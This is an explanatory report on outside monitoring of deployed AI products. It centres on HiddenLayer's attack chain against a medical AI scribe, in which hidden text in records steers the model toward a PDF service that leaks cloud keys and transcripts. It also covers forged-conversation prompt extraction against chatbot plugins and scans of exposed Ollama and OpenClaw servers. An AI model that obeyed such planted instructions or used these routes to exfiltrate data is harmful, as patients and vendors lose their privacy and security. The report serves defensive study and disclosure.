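# How security researchers monitor deployed AI products from the outside

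## What outsiders can see of an AI product

Researchers who monitor an AI product from the outside study it without access to the vendor's code, logs or staff. They work from what any customer, website visitor or network scanner can observe: the product's answers, the traffic between a web page and its servers, services left open on the internet, and the documents that the vendor publishes. This practice resembles older work by security researchers, who test other companies' software and report the flaws, and by social scientists, who audit online platforms by using them as ordinary visitors do.

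In the autumn of 2025, a researcher at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, saw a doctor in a consulting room using an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes from a consultation and related records. According to HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), the firm added the scribe to its list of products to watch because of what the researcher saw.

### The product around the model

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Hardly anyone uses one in that bare state. What people use is a deployed AI product: a model together with the interface, instructions, data connections and servers through which they reach it. The parts stand roughly like this:

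> user → interface → servers [system prompt + user's words + retrieved documents → model ⇄ tools] → interface → user

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with her other medicine. The interface, here a web page, sends her question to the vendor's servers. Software there puts the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) before the question. It then searches a store of medical leaflets and adds passages that seem relevant for the model to use in its answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives all of this as one text. If the product has tools, which are other programs the model can call, the model may request a calculation or an appointment booking, which the servers carry out. The answer goes back to the page, perhaps through a filter, and the servers may keep a copy of the exchange.

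Any of these additions can change the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the chat page and through the API, a programming connection that gives developers more direct use of a model. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Some gaps were much wider. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% through the chat page.

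Wang and colleagues then tried to recreate the chat page's behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulating versions of the vendors' system prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the systems they could test this way. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings also had little effect. They could not rule out that a vendor serves slightly different models through the chat page and the API, which limits the conclusions they can draw about causes. Whatever the cause, an outsider who wants to know how the chat page behaves faces the same gap.

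A chat product can perform better or worse than the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), Claude read 98.6% of eye-chart symbols correctly through the API but only 72% to 74% in the consumer interface. Nearly all of the difference came from a single chart whose symbols all pointed up. The gap can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, scored about the same on both routes (74.8 and 71.7). In a later round, a model with the same name scored 75 through the API and close to zero on the web.

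Reassuring results from testing a model through its API are weak evidence about the product a doctor uses, so anyone assessing that product has to test the product itself.

### What shows and what stays hidden

| Part | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| User | The tester's own account, inputs and settings | Other users' data and conversations |
| Interface | The page, its code, and traffic to and from the tester's browser | Filtering that happens before an answer reaches the browser |
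| System prompt | Its effects, and sometimes its text | Whether a leaked text is complete or current |
| Retrieved documents | Citations, quoted passages, anything the tester supplied | The rest of the store, and how the software ranks passages |
| Model | Answers, how much they vary, the name on the label | The weights (the numbers learned in training) and the exact version |
| Tools | Visible effects, such as a search or a new file | Permissions, keys and failed calls |
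| Servers | Open network services, version numbers, error messages | Server code, logs, and the routing of each request |

The columns describe a well-built product. If a product is badly built, almost anything in the right-hand column can belong in the middle one instead, and such items make up much of what outside researchers find.

Even a careful tester controls only part of the path from question to answer, which Wang and colleagues divided into nine layers. They could hold the typed question, the visible personal settings and the output format steady, but they could imitate the system prompt and the sampling settings only roughly. They could not see the system that schedules requests or the exact version of the model. An outsider can therefore often show that an answer changed without being able to show which layer caused the change.

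### How attacks get in, and what to call them

As the diagram shows, the vendor's instructions, the user's words and the retrieved documents all reach the model together. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many vulnerabilities to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Prompt injection exploits it with text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text, as when a customer tells a shop's assistant to disregard the shop's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside a document, email or web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

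That title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent the older attack by telling the database which part of its input is data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because it only predicts the next piece of text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

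A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its vendor's rules forbid, for instance by presenting a request for weapon instructions as a scene in a play. A jailbreak doesn't have to involve anyone else's data, but an indirect injection can make a product harm the person using it.

Whether an injection does damage depends on what the rest of the system does with the model's output. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. For example, a server that runs commands written by a model should verify them first. An attack chain is a sequence of weaknesses, each enabling the next, that leads from an attacker's first input to a harm. In the chain HiddenLayer describes for the scribe, hidden text in an imported medical record steers the model, whose output then exploits a PDF service that can reach the vendor's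 passwords. Many chains end in exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone who should not have it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. A flaw therefore need not involve an attack. A vulnerability is a flaw that allows a breach of security policy. Recommending a dangerous dose is a flaw in a chatbot, while handing over another patient's record is also a vulnerability.

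In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Madrid-García and Rujas told the developers of a patient chatbot about its leaks in April 2026 and published *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* in May without naming the product. A CVE is a public identifier for a specific vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak, a flaw through which an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, according to the email-security company Paubox. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a server from the internet without a login would typically score above 9, in the "critical" band.

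### Three degrees of access

"Publicly accessible" is a slippery phrase in this field, because it can cover three activities that differ a good deal in risk.

Passive observation means examining what a product shows or sends to anyone, such as by reading its privacy page or noting which AI service a website loads. Active probing means sending inputs chosen to test the product, using the tester's own account and putting only the tester's own data at risk. Wang and colleagues did this with eleven accounts and limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours to avoid burdening the vendors. Neither category includes accessing data or systems that the vendor did not intend the tester to reach, even if nothing blocked access.

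Madrid-García and Rujas typed an ordinary question into a patient chatbot and used the browser's built-in developer tools to read the traffic that followed, which included the chatbot's system prompt. Reading what one's own browser sends and receives is passive observation, even when the contents are startling. But as they typed, the product's suggestion feature also sent back questions that earlier users had asked. A tester can therefore receive other people's data without trying to, and the sensible course then is to note the leak and stop collecting.

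The traffic also contained addresses on the vendor's servers, some of which answered without a login. Opening one is at least probing rather than observation, since no ordinary user would send that request. How serious it is depends on what the address returns. A page reporting that the server is running harms nobody. One of the addresses that Madrid-García and Rujas opened returned stored conversations between patients and the chatbot, which were plainly not meant for them. The lack of a login requirement did not give them permission to read those conversations. In their defence, it is hard to confirm a leak like this without seeing at least one record, and they did not try to identify users or get into the server logs.

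Using a key found in the traffic goes further than reading the traffic. Madrid-García and Rujas report that they sent requests using addresses and credentials from the chatbot's own messages, and they stress that any visitor to the site had the same ones. This shows how bad the exposure was, but it is weaker evidence that they had permission. Some web services deliberately give every visitor a public key and rely on the server to limit what it opens, and using such a key as the page itself does is unremarkable. Using it to reach records the page never displays is access of the most serious degree, and so is any use of a key that the vendor exposed by mistake. A researcher can usually report that a key is visible without trying it.

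In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. SC Magazine reported that the department also said it would not pursue trivial breaches of a company's terms of service, which matters for probing because chatbot terms may restrict automated queries. But Krebs on Security (2022) noted that researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits. A vendor's own disclosure policy may promise more or less protection.

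### The view from inside

A vendor can monitor its own product far more closely than any outsider can. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works. Outsiders cannot see these logs, so they cannot tell how many users a flaw has affected or whether anyone has already exploited it.

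Even with access to its logs, a company can miss problems that users notice. In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs, one of which sent up to 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers in the worst hour. The company's evaluations had not captured the decline, and its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations, made the complaints harder to investigate. The users had noticed a real problem but could not have found its cause, and their reports looked contradictory because many other users saw normal service.

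A similar problem occurred in 2026, but only in the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products. It reports that the API was unaffected, so someone monitoring Claude only through the API would have missed all three. One bug, which Willison (2026) singled out, repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, making Claude seem forgetful.

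Outsiders are also well placed to compare a product with the vendor's promises. According to the patient chatbot's published description, it did not store chat histories, but Madrid-García and Rujas found them. An alarm for unusual activity would probably not have gone off, because the system normally stored conversations.

A vendor can also share information that no outside test could reveal. In a pilot using conversations from April and May 2026, Anthropic gave outside partners, including the evaluation group METR, summaries of how people use Claude. Anthropic staff reviewed every summary before release, so the partners saw only what the company had agreed to share.

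Researchers without such an arrangement work in four steps: finding, watching, documenting and disclosing. Finding means learning that a product exists, who relies on it and what sits behind it. Watching means putting the same questions to the same interface repeatedly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, two runs of the same question through a chat page disagreed on correctness about one time in twenty, so a single changed answer proves little. Documenting means recording each step of an attack so that the vendor can reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Disclosing means getting the record to someone who can fix the product before the record reaches someone who would exploit it.

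## A medical scribe noticed at a doctor's appointment

In autumn 2025, a HiddenLayer researcher noticed an AI scribe at a medical appointment. HiddenLayer reports that the scribe documented visits for more than two million patients a week, in several countries and in nearly every kind of practice from dentistry to emergency care. The firm's threat research team worked out an attack chain in no more than two hours. HiddenLayer published its account on 2 July 2026 without naming the vendor.

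### From a patient's file to the vendor's keys

The attack starts when someone hides instructions in a medical document so that software will read them but a person will not see them. They can be in the file's metadata, in the text layer behind a scanned page, or in unusual character codes. HiddenLayer lists referral letters, cardiology reports, dental images and psychological evaluations as documents that could carry such instructions. The attacker doesn't need an account with the clinic or the vendor, only a chance to add a file to the patient's record at some earlier point.

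People already try this outside medicine. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), a plaintiff in a case against the New York Bariatric Group hid an instruction in a court filing, in white 3-point text, telling any AI that processed it to take his side. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media does not mention any AI system that followed the instruction, so the case doesn't show that the trick works.

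The trust boundary at this first step lies between whoever wrote the document and the clinic that accepts it. A clinic or vendor can defend it by discarding everything a human reader could not see, for instance by turning each page into an image and reading the text back from the image. This would remove white text on a white page, but not an instruction written in plain sight.

Next, a clinician imports the record, a routine task that moves the file from the record system into the model's input. HiddenLayer reports that the scribe had no filter at this step and raised no alert. A scanner that held back suspicious files would have been the natural control. It would have made the attack less likely to succeed, but scanners miss some attacks.

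The model then follows the hidden text because it does not reliably separate data from instructions. HiddenLayer blames a weak system prompt, which the attacker's instructions could override, but no wording of a system prompt can completely prevent this failure. The dependable control is to check the model's output. If a scribe's notes should contain only plain text under a few fixed headings, ordinary software can reject anything else.

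No such check protected the boundary between the model and the vendor's servers. HiddenLayer found that the vendor's backend services treated all of the model's output as safe. An attacker who misled the model could therefore use it to pass an exploit to the service that turned its notes into PDF documents, which had a serious vulnerability of its own. The vendor could have protected this boundary by cleaning the output before it reached the PDF service and by running that service in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no access to anything valuable.

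Finally, the stolen data has to leave, and HiddenLayer describes two routes. The data could be hidden in a normal-looking PDF, in an invisible layer, a metadata field or an embedded object, or it could go directly to the attacker through a webhook, an automatic message from one server to another. The boundary is the edge of the vendor's network, which the vendor could have defended by blocking outgoing connections from the PDF service and stripping hidden content from finished documents. HiddenLayer does not explain how the attacker would get the PDF, since it goes to the clinician. An attacker posing as a patient could perhaps ask for a copy of the letter.

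### Why a PDF service exposed everything

HiddenLayer calls the PDF service the root cause, and that seems right. Many such services work like a web browser without a screen. They receive a page of markup, fetch the images and files it refers to, and turn the result into a PDF. The files they fetch can include the server's own. HiddenLayer does not name the library or explain its flaw, but it says an attacker could read internal files, map internal systems and retrieve environment variables, which fits this pattern.

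Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. HiddenLayer's list of exposed secrets includes full credentials for the vendor's Google and Amazon cloud accounts, private keys, keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, payment credentials and database passwords. A key generally works for whoever holds it, so an attacker who has the cloud credentials can access the vendor's storage directly and no longer needs the hidden letter, the clinician or the model.

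HiddenLayer reports that the exposure included records of every customer organisation, connections with the electronic health record suppliers Epic and Veradigm, and all transcripts of doctor-patient conversations from the previous two weeks. If each of the two million weekly patients had one transcribed visit, that would be about four million conversations.

If the vendor had run the same faulty library in a sandbox, with no keys and no network connection, the hidden text would still have misled the model. That is a real problem in a tool that writes medical notes, but the attacker would have gained little more than a strange PDF. A model that resisted the injection would have left the faulty service vulnerable to other input. Clinicians normally edit a draft before they export it, so if this scribe let them put their own text into the PDF, a hostile user might have reached the flaw without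 involving the model. HiddenLayer does not discuss that possibility. The model let strangers without an account reach the flaw.

### How much HiddenLayer demonstrated

The published account includes no test log and doesn't describe the files the researchers used, so readers have to judge it largely by its wording and detail. The detail about the PDF service is fairly persuasive. HiddenLayer names particular tools whose keys it says the flaw exposed, including the vendor's analytics software, and gives a specific window for the transcripts. Some of those names might appear on the vendor's public list of suppliers, but HiddenLayer says the flaw exposed keys for all of them. Its researchers most likely did get secrets out of the service.

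Other parts of the account look more like inference. HiddenLayer doesn't claim to have tested dental images, cardiology reports and multilingual documents individually, and it's doubtful that anyone tried all three within two hours. It says only that an attacker "could" exfiltrate data. HiddenLayer also states flatly that the scribe had no monitoring of AI behaviour and no detection of prompt injection, which an outsider can't fully support. The researchers could see that nothing blocked them or warned the user, but not whether their tests triggered an alert in the vendor's logs.

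The figure of two million a week counts patients whose visits the scribe documented, not people whose data leaked. The account's title, *The Silent Global Breach*, suggests a completed attack, but HiddenLayer reports no use of the chain by anyone except its own researchers.

HiddenLayer presents the work as part of its routine monitoring of "publicly visible AI behavior", but the work went beyond what was publicly visible. A scribe does not display its server's passwords to ordinary users. Someone presumably had to probe the product actively, by giving it a specially made input and inspecting the output, to learn that the PDF service would reveal them. The output included a real credential, which the vendor never meant the testers to have. HiddenLayer does not mention having the vendor's permission or using a separate test system.

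The biggest unknown is whether the researchers used any of the credentials. They could have read a database password in a PDF and stopped there. They knew that the exposed material included two weeks of transcripts, which suggests they looked further, although they could have learned this from a list of dated files without opening a transcript. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* requires outsiders who test the company's own systems to stop testing once a finding gives them access to systems or data, go no further into the system, take no data and report immediately. If the same rule had applied to the scribe, the test would have ended at the first readable key. It may have ended there, but readers can't tell from the account.

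### Whether the vendor's certificates required a defence

The vendor claimed on its Trust Center, a web page listing its security credentials, that it complied with SOC 2, HIPAA and ISO 27001, as well as European and Canadian privacy law. HiddenLayer argues that a vendor could meet all of these requirements and still be vulnerable to attack, because none of them requires protection against prompt injection, checks on what a model sends to other systems, or isolation of the model from sensitive servers.

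The core requirements of all three frameworks oblige an organisation to identify its own risks and address them, and the scribe's weaknesses fall well within that duty. The argument has some literal support, because these requirements are general and don't single out prompt injection, but they single out few other attacks either.

HIPAA is the US health privacy law, so a vendor that claims to comply with it is claiming to obey the law. Its Security Rule binds healthcare providers and their "business associates", companies that handle patient data for them. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* concludes that HIPAA will regulate AI scribes. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the rule's text in the online edition of US federal regulations, requires protection against "reasonably anticipated threats",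 a thorough analysis of risks, measures that reduce those risks to a reasonable level, and a new evaluation when operations change.

Adding a language model to a product that handles medical records is clearly a change in operations. Prompt injection was very likely a reasonably anticipated threat in autumn 2025, since NIST described the weakness that year. The rule lets organisations weigh cost, size and the probability of harm, so a small vendor might say it judged malicious instructions in a referral letter unlikely, but it would have more trouble explaining why its PDF generator could read the keys to its cloud accounts.

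ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The current text, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), requires an organisation to identify risks to its information and determine "all controls that are necessary" to treat them. The organisation must then compare its choices with a reference list in an annex to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls. The list includes secure coding and security testing, but ISO notes that it is not exhaustive. A company therefore still has to deal with prompt injection, even though the list doesn't mention it.

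SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, based on criteria from the AICPA, the American accountancy body. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists the introduction of new technologies as a source of risk for a company. Colby (2023), an auditor, describes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* a later update that added guidance on finding vulnerabilities in system components and assessing changes in threats.

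| Weakness in the scribe | HIPAA Security Rule | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 criteria and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported records could steer the model | Analyse risks thoroughly; re-evaluate after changes | Assess risks; gather threat intelligence | Consider risks from new technologies |
| The PDF service trusted its input | Reduce known risks to a reasonable level | Code securely; test security during development | Identify vulnerable components |
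| The service could reach keys it did not need | Limit access to people and programs with granted rights | Restrict privileged access; segregate networks | Prevent unauthorised access |
| Data could leave unnoticed | Record and examine system activity | Prevent data leakage; monitor for anomalies | Detect security deviations |

The PDF service is the weakest example for HiddenLayer's argument, because the fault would have been serious in a product with no AI. *Secure Coding*, a guide to ISO 27001 from the compliance company ISMS.online, rules out passwords written into program code. It also tells developers to check before release whether the software exposes an attack surface and whether each component gets only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege). A document generator that can reach the vendor's cloud credentials fails that check, whether or not its text comes from an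 AI.

A better version of HiddenLayer's argument is that a hospital learns very little from a badge on a Trust Center. Colby explains that the SOC 2 criteria do not define which controls a company must have. The company chooses controls it believes meet the criteria, and it doesn't have to satisfy every point of the more detailed guidance. AICPA also ties the assessment to the company's commitments to its customers. A "type 1" report covers only the description and design of the controls, while a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period and includes the auditor's tests and results. HiddenLayer does not state which type the vendor had, or whether the audit covered the PDF service.

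ISO certification has a similar weakness. OWASP SAMM, a project that helps companies measure their software security, describes the ISO standard as "a mile wide and an inch deep" in *How ISO and SAMM complement each other*. The project considers certification useful overall, but warns that in rare cases a company can gather enough proof to pass an audit without really improving its security. Secure development is especially prone to this, and ISO did not have a separate control for secure coding until 2022.

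The vendor may well have passed its audits honestly. If its list of risks never included a referral letter that takes over the model, an auditor working from that list may have had no control to test. The standards already called for this work, but an audit can fail to reveal that nobody did it. Adding prompt injection to the standards, as HiddenLayer recommends, would at least make vendors and auditors consider it. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* makes a related point about certified scribes, though there is no evidence that Heidi Health is HiddenLayer's unnamed vendor.

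American regulators have slowly started to move in this direction. The US health department (HHS) proposed stronger security requirements in its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Proposed Changes to HIPAA Security Rule*, organisations would have to include AI software in their technology inventory and consider in their risk analysis which patient data an AI tool can reach and who receives its output. The second requirement nearly describes the scribe's problem. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and the law firm suspects that only some of the proposals will survive. The existing rule stays in force until then, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

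A hospital choosing a scribe can ask for the type 2 report instead of accepting the badge, and check whether the auditor's tests covered document import and PDF creation. HiddenLayer similarly advises healthcare providers to ask for prompt injection testing, audit the services that generate documents, and require separation between AI components and the rest of the infrastructure.

### The missing vendor, dates and fix

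HiddenLayer does not say when it told the vendor, whether the vendor replied, or whether anyone has fixed the flaw. The omission is odd given the firm's disclosure policy. It normally allows 60 days from discovery or report, with a possible 30-day extension, and then publishes an advisory through the CVE programme, its blog and social media. If a vendor does not acknowledge a report within 15 days, the firm shortens the wait to 45 days. Even if the researcher's appointment was at the end of autumn, the extended period would have ended in March 2026, more than three months before the account appeared.

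HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, its list of the flaws it has found, names the affected product in nearly every entry. In October 2025, around the time of the scribe discovery, it named the coding tools Windsurf and Qodo Gen. It has no entry for a medical scribe up to September 2026. The lack of a CVE number would not explain this absence, since HiddenLayer also lists flaws under its own identifiers. No vendor appears to have responded publicly to the account, and no news organisation appears to have identified the product.

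HiddenLayer may have had good reasons not to name the scribe. If the flaw was still unfixed in July 2026, naming the product would have directed attackers to it, and the vendor may have agreed to publication only if it wasn't named. But HiddenLayer could have reported a fix without naming the vendor. Clinics can't tell whether their own scribe was the vulnerable one, and other researchers don't know which product to retest. Whether the vendor had a legal duty to notify its customers or their patients depends partly on the same missing facts.

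HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in this issue. The account ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, and HiddenLayer's *Secure AI for Patient Care* offers healthcare organisations continuous monitoring for prompt injection and data leakage. The account also recommends that regulators require runtime protection for AI models, the kind of product HiddenLayer makes. Two months after the account came out, HiddenLayer's *In the News* announced that the firm had raised $100 million, partly to expand its runtime security products.

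A commercial interest doesn't make the finding false, and companies with a product to sell do much of the research in this field. But it may have influenced the emphasis. The account focuses on AI-specific defences and on the fact that older standards don't require them. It also advises vendors to sandbox the PDF service and keep credentials away from anything the model can influence. Those two measures would have contained most of the damage, and the vendor's own engineers could have taken both without buying an AI security product.

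## Finding AI products across the web and the internet

To find out how many products share a weakness or how many people use them, researchers pick a trait that every copy of a product has, such as a file name in a web page or a particular reply from a server, and search millions of pages or addresses for it. A chance sighting like the one that led HiddenLayer to its scribe can't answer these questions.

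### Chatbots on ordinary websites

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin, a ready-made component that passes visitors' messages to a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins. Seven work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten work on any site.

A page with a chatbot plugin contains code that makes the visitor's browser load the plugin's files, and the address of those files often includes the plugin's name. Kaya and colleagues noted such a marker for each plugin and searched for the markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they didn't have to visit millions of sites. The August 2024 archive covers 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them had a marker. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474.

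A marker identifies the plugin but reveals little about how it works. Kaya and colleagues therefore installed each plugin on their own test site and read the requests between the browser and the server. With eight of the plugins, the browser resent some or all of the earlier conversation with every new message, and the server did not check whether the visitor had altered it. An attacker could forge earlier chatbot replies or, in seven of the eight, add messages that the model treats like its system prompt. In controlled tests, these forgeries made attacks three to eight times as effective.

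The other main weakness is that fifteen plugins can copy text from the host website into the chatbot's store of documents without separating the owner's words from those of customers. Anyone who can post a product review could therefore attempt an indirect prompt injection. To see how often chatbots take in customers' text, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 36 of which displayed customer reviews. Without planting any text, they asked each of the 36 chatbots about complaints in the existing reviews, and 13 gave details that could only have come from those reviews. The resulting estimate of 13% is rough (the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%), and it may be low because several chatbots refused to discuss customers at all.

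About 8,000 sites used the eight plugins that accepted forged conversations. That estimate combines results from test installations with a count of sites that had the plugins' markers, and a marker doesn't guarantee a working chatbot. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites by hand, 195 were still online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. When a chatbot didn't answer, the most common reason was that the owner had used up the site's OpenAI quota. If the proportion of working chatbots is the same across the 8,000 sites, an attacker could have deceived about 5,000 of them with a forged conversation.

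The researchers also tested the most popular plugin directly, by sending forged messages to chatbots on 300 live sites that used it. They obtained the system prompts of 219, whereas a plain request worked only 1% of the time. They included their contact details in every request, offered site owners a way to opt out and kept the prompts private. The plugin's maker invited security research through a bug bounty programme, but the owners of the 300 sites had not agreed to take part. Forging messages to obtain text that an owner meant to keep private goes well beyond observation. The researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools, such as web search or appointment booking, without sending any messages, because the plugin listed those tools in the page's code.

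Counting sites by plugin is useful because one fix to a plugin can protect thousands of them. The maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers by December 2024, and about 7,600 sites were using that plugin in April 2025. The figure of 8,000 therefore applies to August 2024 and would be too high for later dates.

The figure also does not cover all chatbots. Kaya and colleagues left out the systems that larger companies tend to buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, and site builders such as Wix, which often run the chatbot on their own servers and leave no distinctive marker in the page.

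### Model servers open to the internet

Some AI products have no public web page to crawl. Ollama, for example, is a free program for running a language model on one's own computer. Researchers find copies exposed to the internet by scanning, which means sending a short request to a very large number of internet addresses and reading the replies.

Programs on a computer receive connections through numbered ports, and Ollama normally uses port 11434. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, and it has no login unless the owner puts one in front of it. Any program can use any port, so scanners examine the reply to identify the program. Many services send a banner, a line of text with the program's name and often its version. If there is no helpful banner, researchers use a response signature, a set of features that only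 one product's replies should have. An Ollama server returns its version in response to one standard request and a list of its models in response to another, and the two replies together identify it fairly well.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports on a scan that the security company ran with Censys, a firm that maps the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

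Most of these hosts were not there for long. SentinelOne saw 36% of them only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced three-quarters of all observations. The headline figure therefore includes every host visible at some point in nearly ten months, and far fewer were open on any given day. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February 2026. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 current hosts from the search engine Shodan, and a separate year-long study that accumulated 152,137. The LeakIX and Shodan counts roughly match the number of hosts that SentinelOne saw more than 100 times, while the year-long total roughly matches SentinelOne's headline figure.

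Some of the hosts that appeared only briefly may be the same computers under new addresses. Home internet providers often reassign addresses, and 56% of SentinelOne's hosts were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes, so one home computer could be counted several times in a year. Undercounting also occurs, when several servers share one address. SentinelOne does not estimate either effect.

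A scan also reveals little about who owns the server it finds. SentinelOne could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the hosts in its study, depending on the method. Where the network is known, it usually belongs to an internet provider or cloud company rather than the server's owner, so a clinic's server can look the same as a student's.

Ollama is one of many such programs. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) looked for 15 of them and found 320,102 public services.

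### Decoys among the servers

Some apparent servers are honeypots, decoys that imitate a real service to record attacks. Elzer and colleagues built one that copies Ollama's replies without running a model. It lists plausible models, waits about as long as a real server would before replying, does simple sums and repeats words on request. A scan that reads only the version and the list of models would count it as genuine. A harder question might expose it, but putting questions to every server a scan finds means using strangers' computers to run the test.

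Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy copies, too few to distort a count of 20,000. But other groups also run decoys, and more convincing decoys are harder to exclude from the count.

Unlike scans, the decoys help show whether anyone attacks these servers. In 84 days, the four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Nearly 80% of the requests were only for the version or details of the models, which a harmless research scan would also request. Others were plainly hostile attempts to read password files and cloud credentials, and some attackers tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Just 45 addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models onto the server. Interest seems to depend on what a decoy resembles. Over about five weeks, SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) recorded only 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw, Claude or similar names on a decoy that did not imitate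 an AI product.

### Five counts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, where it can execute commands and send messages. Its control panel should be reachable only from that computer, but many owners have opened it to the internet. Published counts of exposed panels in early 2026 differ by a factor of more than 20.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) searched for web pages with either of two titles that OpenClaw's control panel used. SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, ran its own scans. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates the firm's report to 9 February, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the details. A much higher figure appeared three days later. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels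 takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes it as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) each give a figure for the end of March.

| Date in 2026 | Reported count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 instances | Censys |
| 9 February | 28,663 addresses (40,000 agents in the headline) | Techzine |
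| 12 February | More than 135,000 instances | Constantinescu |
| Late March | More than 500,000 instances | *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 live instances | CyberDesserts |

OpenClaw was spreading quickly, which may explain part of the rise in February. But that growth can't explain the eightfold difference between the last two rows, which are days apart. Both figures supposedly come from live checks, so they can't both measure the same thing. The lower figure is more trustworthy because it includes only machines that answered a Censys probe that day and matched the product's signature.

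Signatures can also miss copies of a product that has been renamed. Censys' January search used two panel titles taken from OpenClaw's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any copy whose panel displayed a newer title.

### From exposed to exploitable

An exposed panel may still require a password or run a version with no known flaw. SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 instances, 45% of the addresses it found, were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the owner's machine. The reports that *ASTELD* cites put the number of directly exploitable instances at a little over 15,000, or 3% of 500,000. The estimates of exposure grew about seventeenfold between the two sources, while the estimates of exploitable machines hardly changed. The number of exploitable machines is more useful for judging how urgent the problem is, and probably more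 reliable.

Even that number is usually inferred. A scanner can identify a product's software version and look up its known flaws, but it can't confirm that an attack would work without carrying one out. Occasionally somebody goes further. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a January case in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw panels, and lists access to credentials and the ability to run commands among the consequences.

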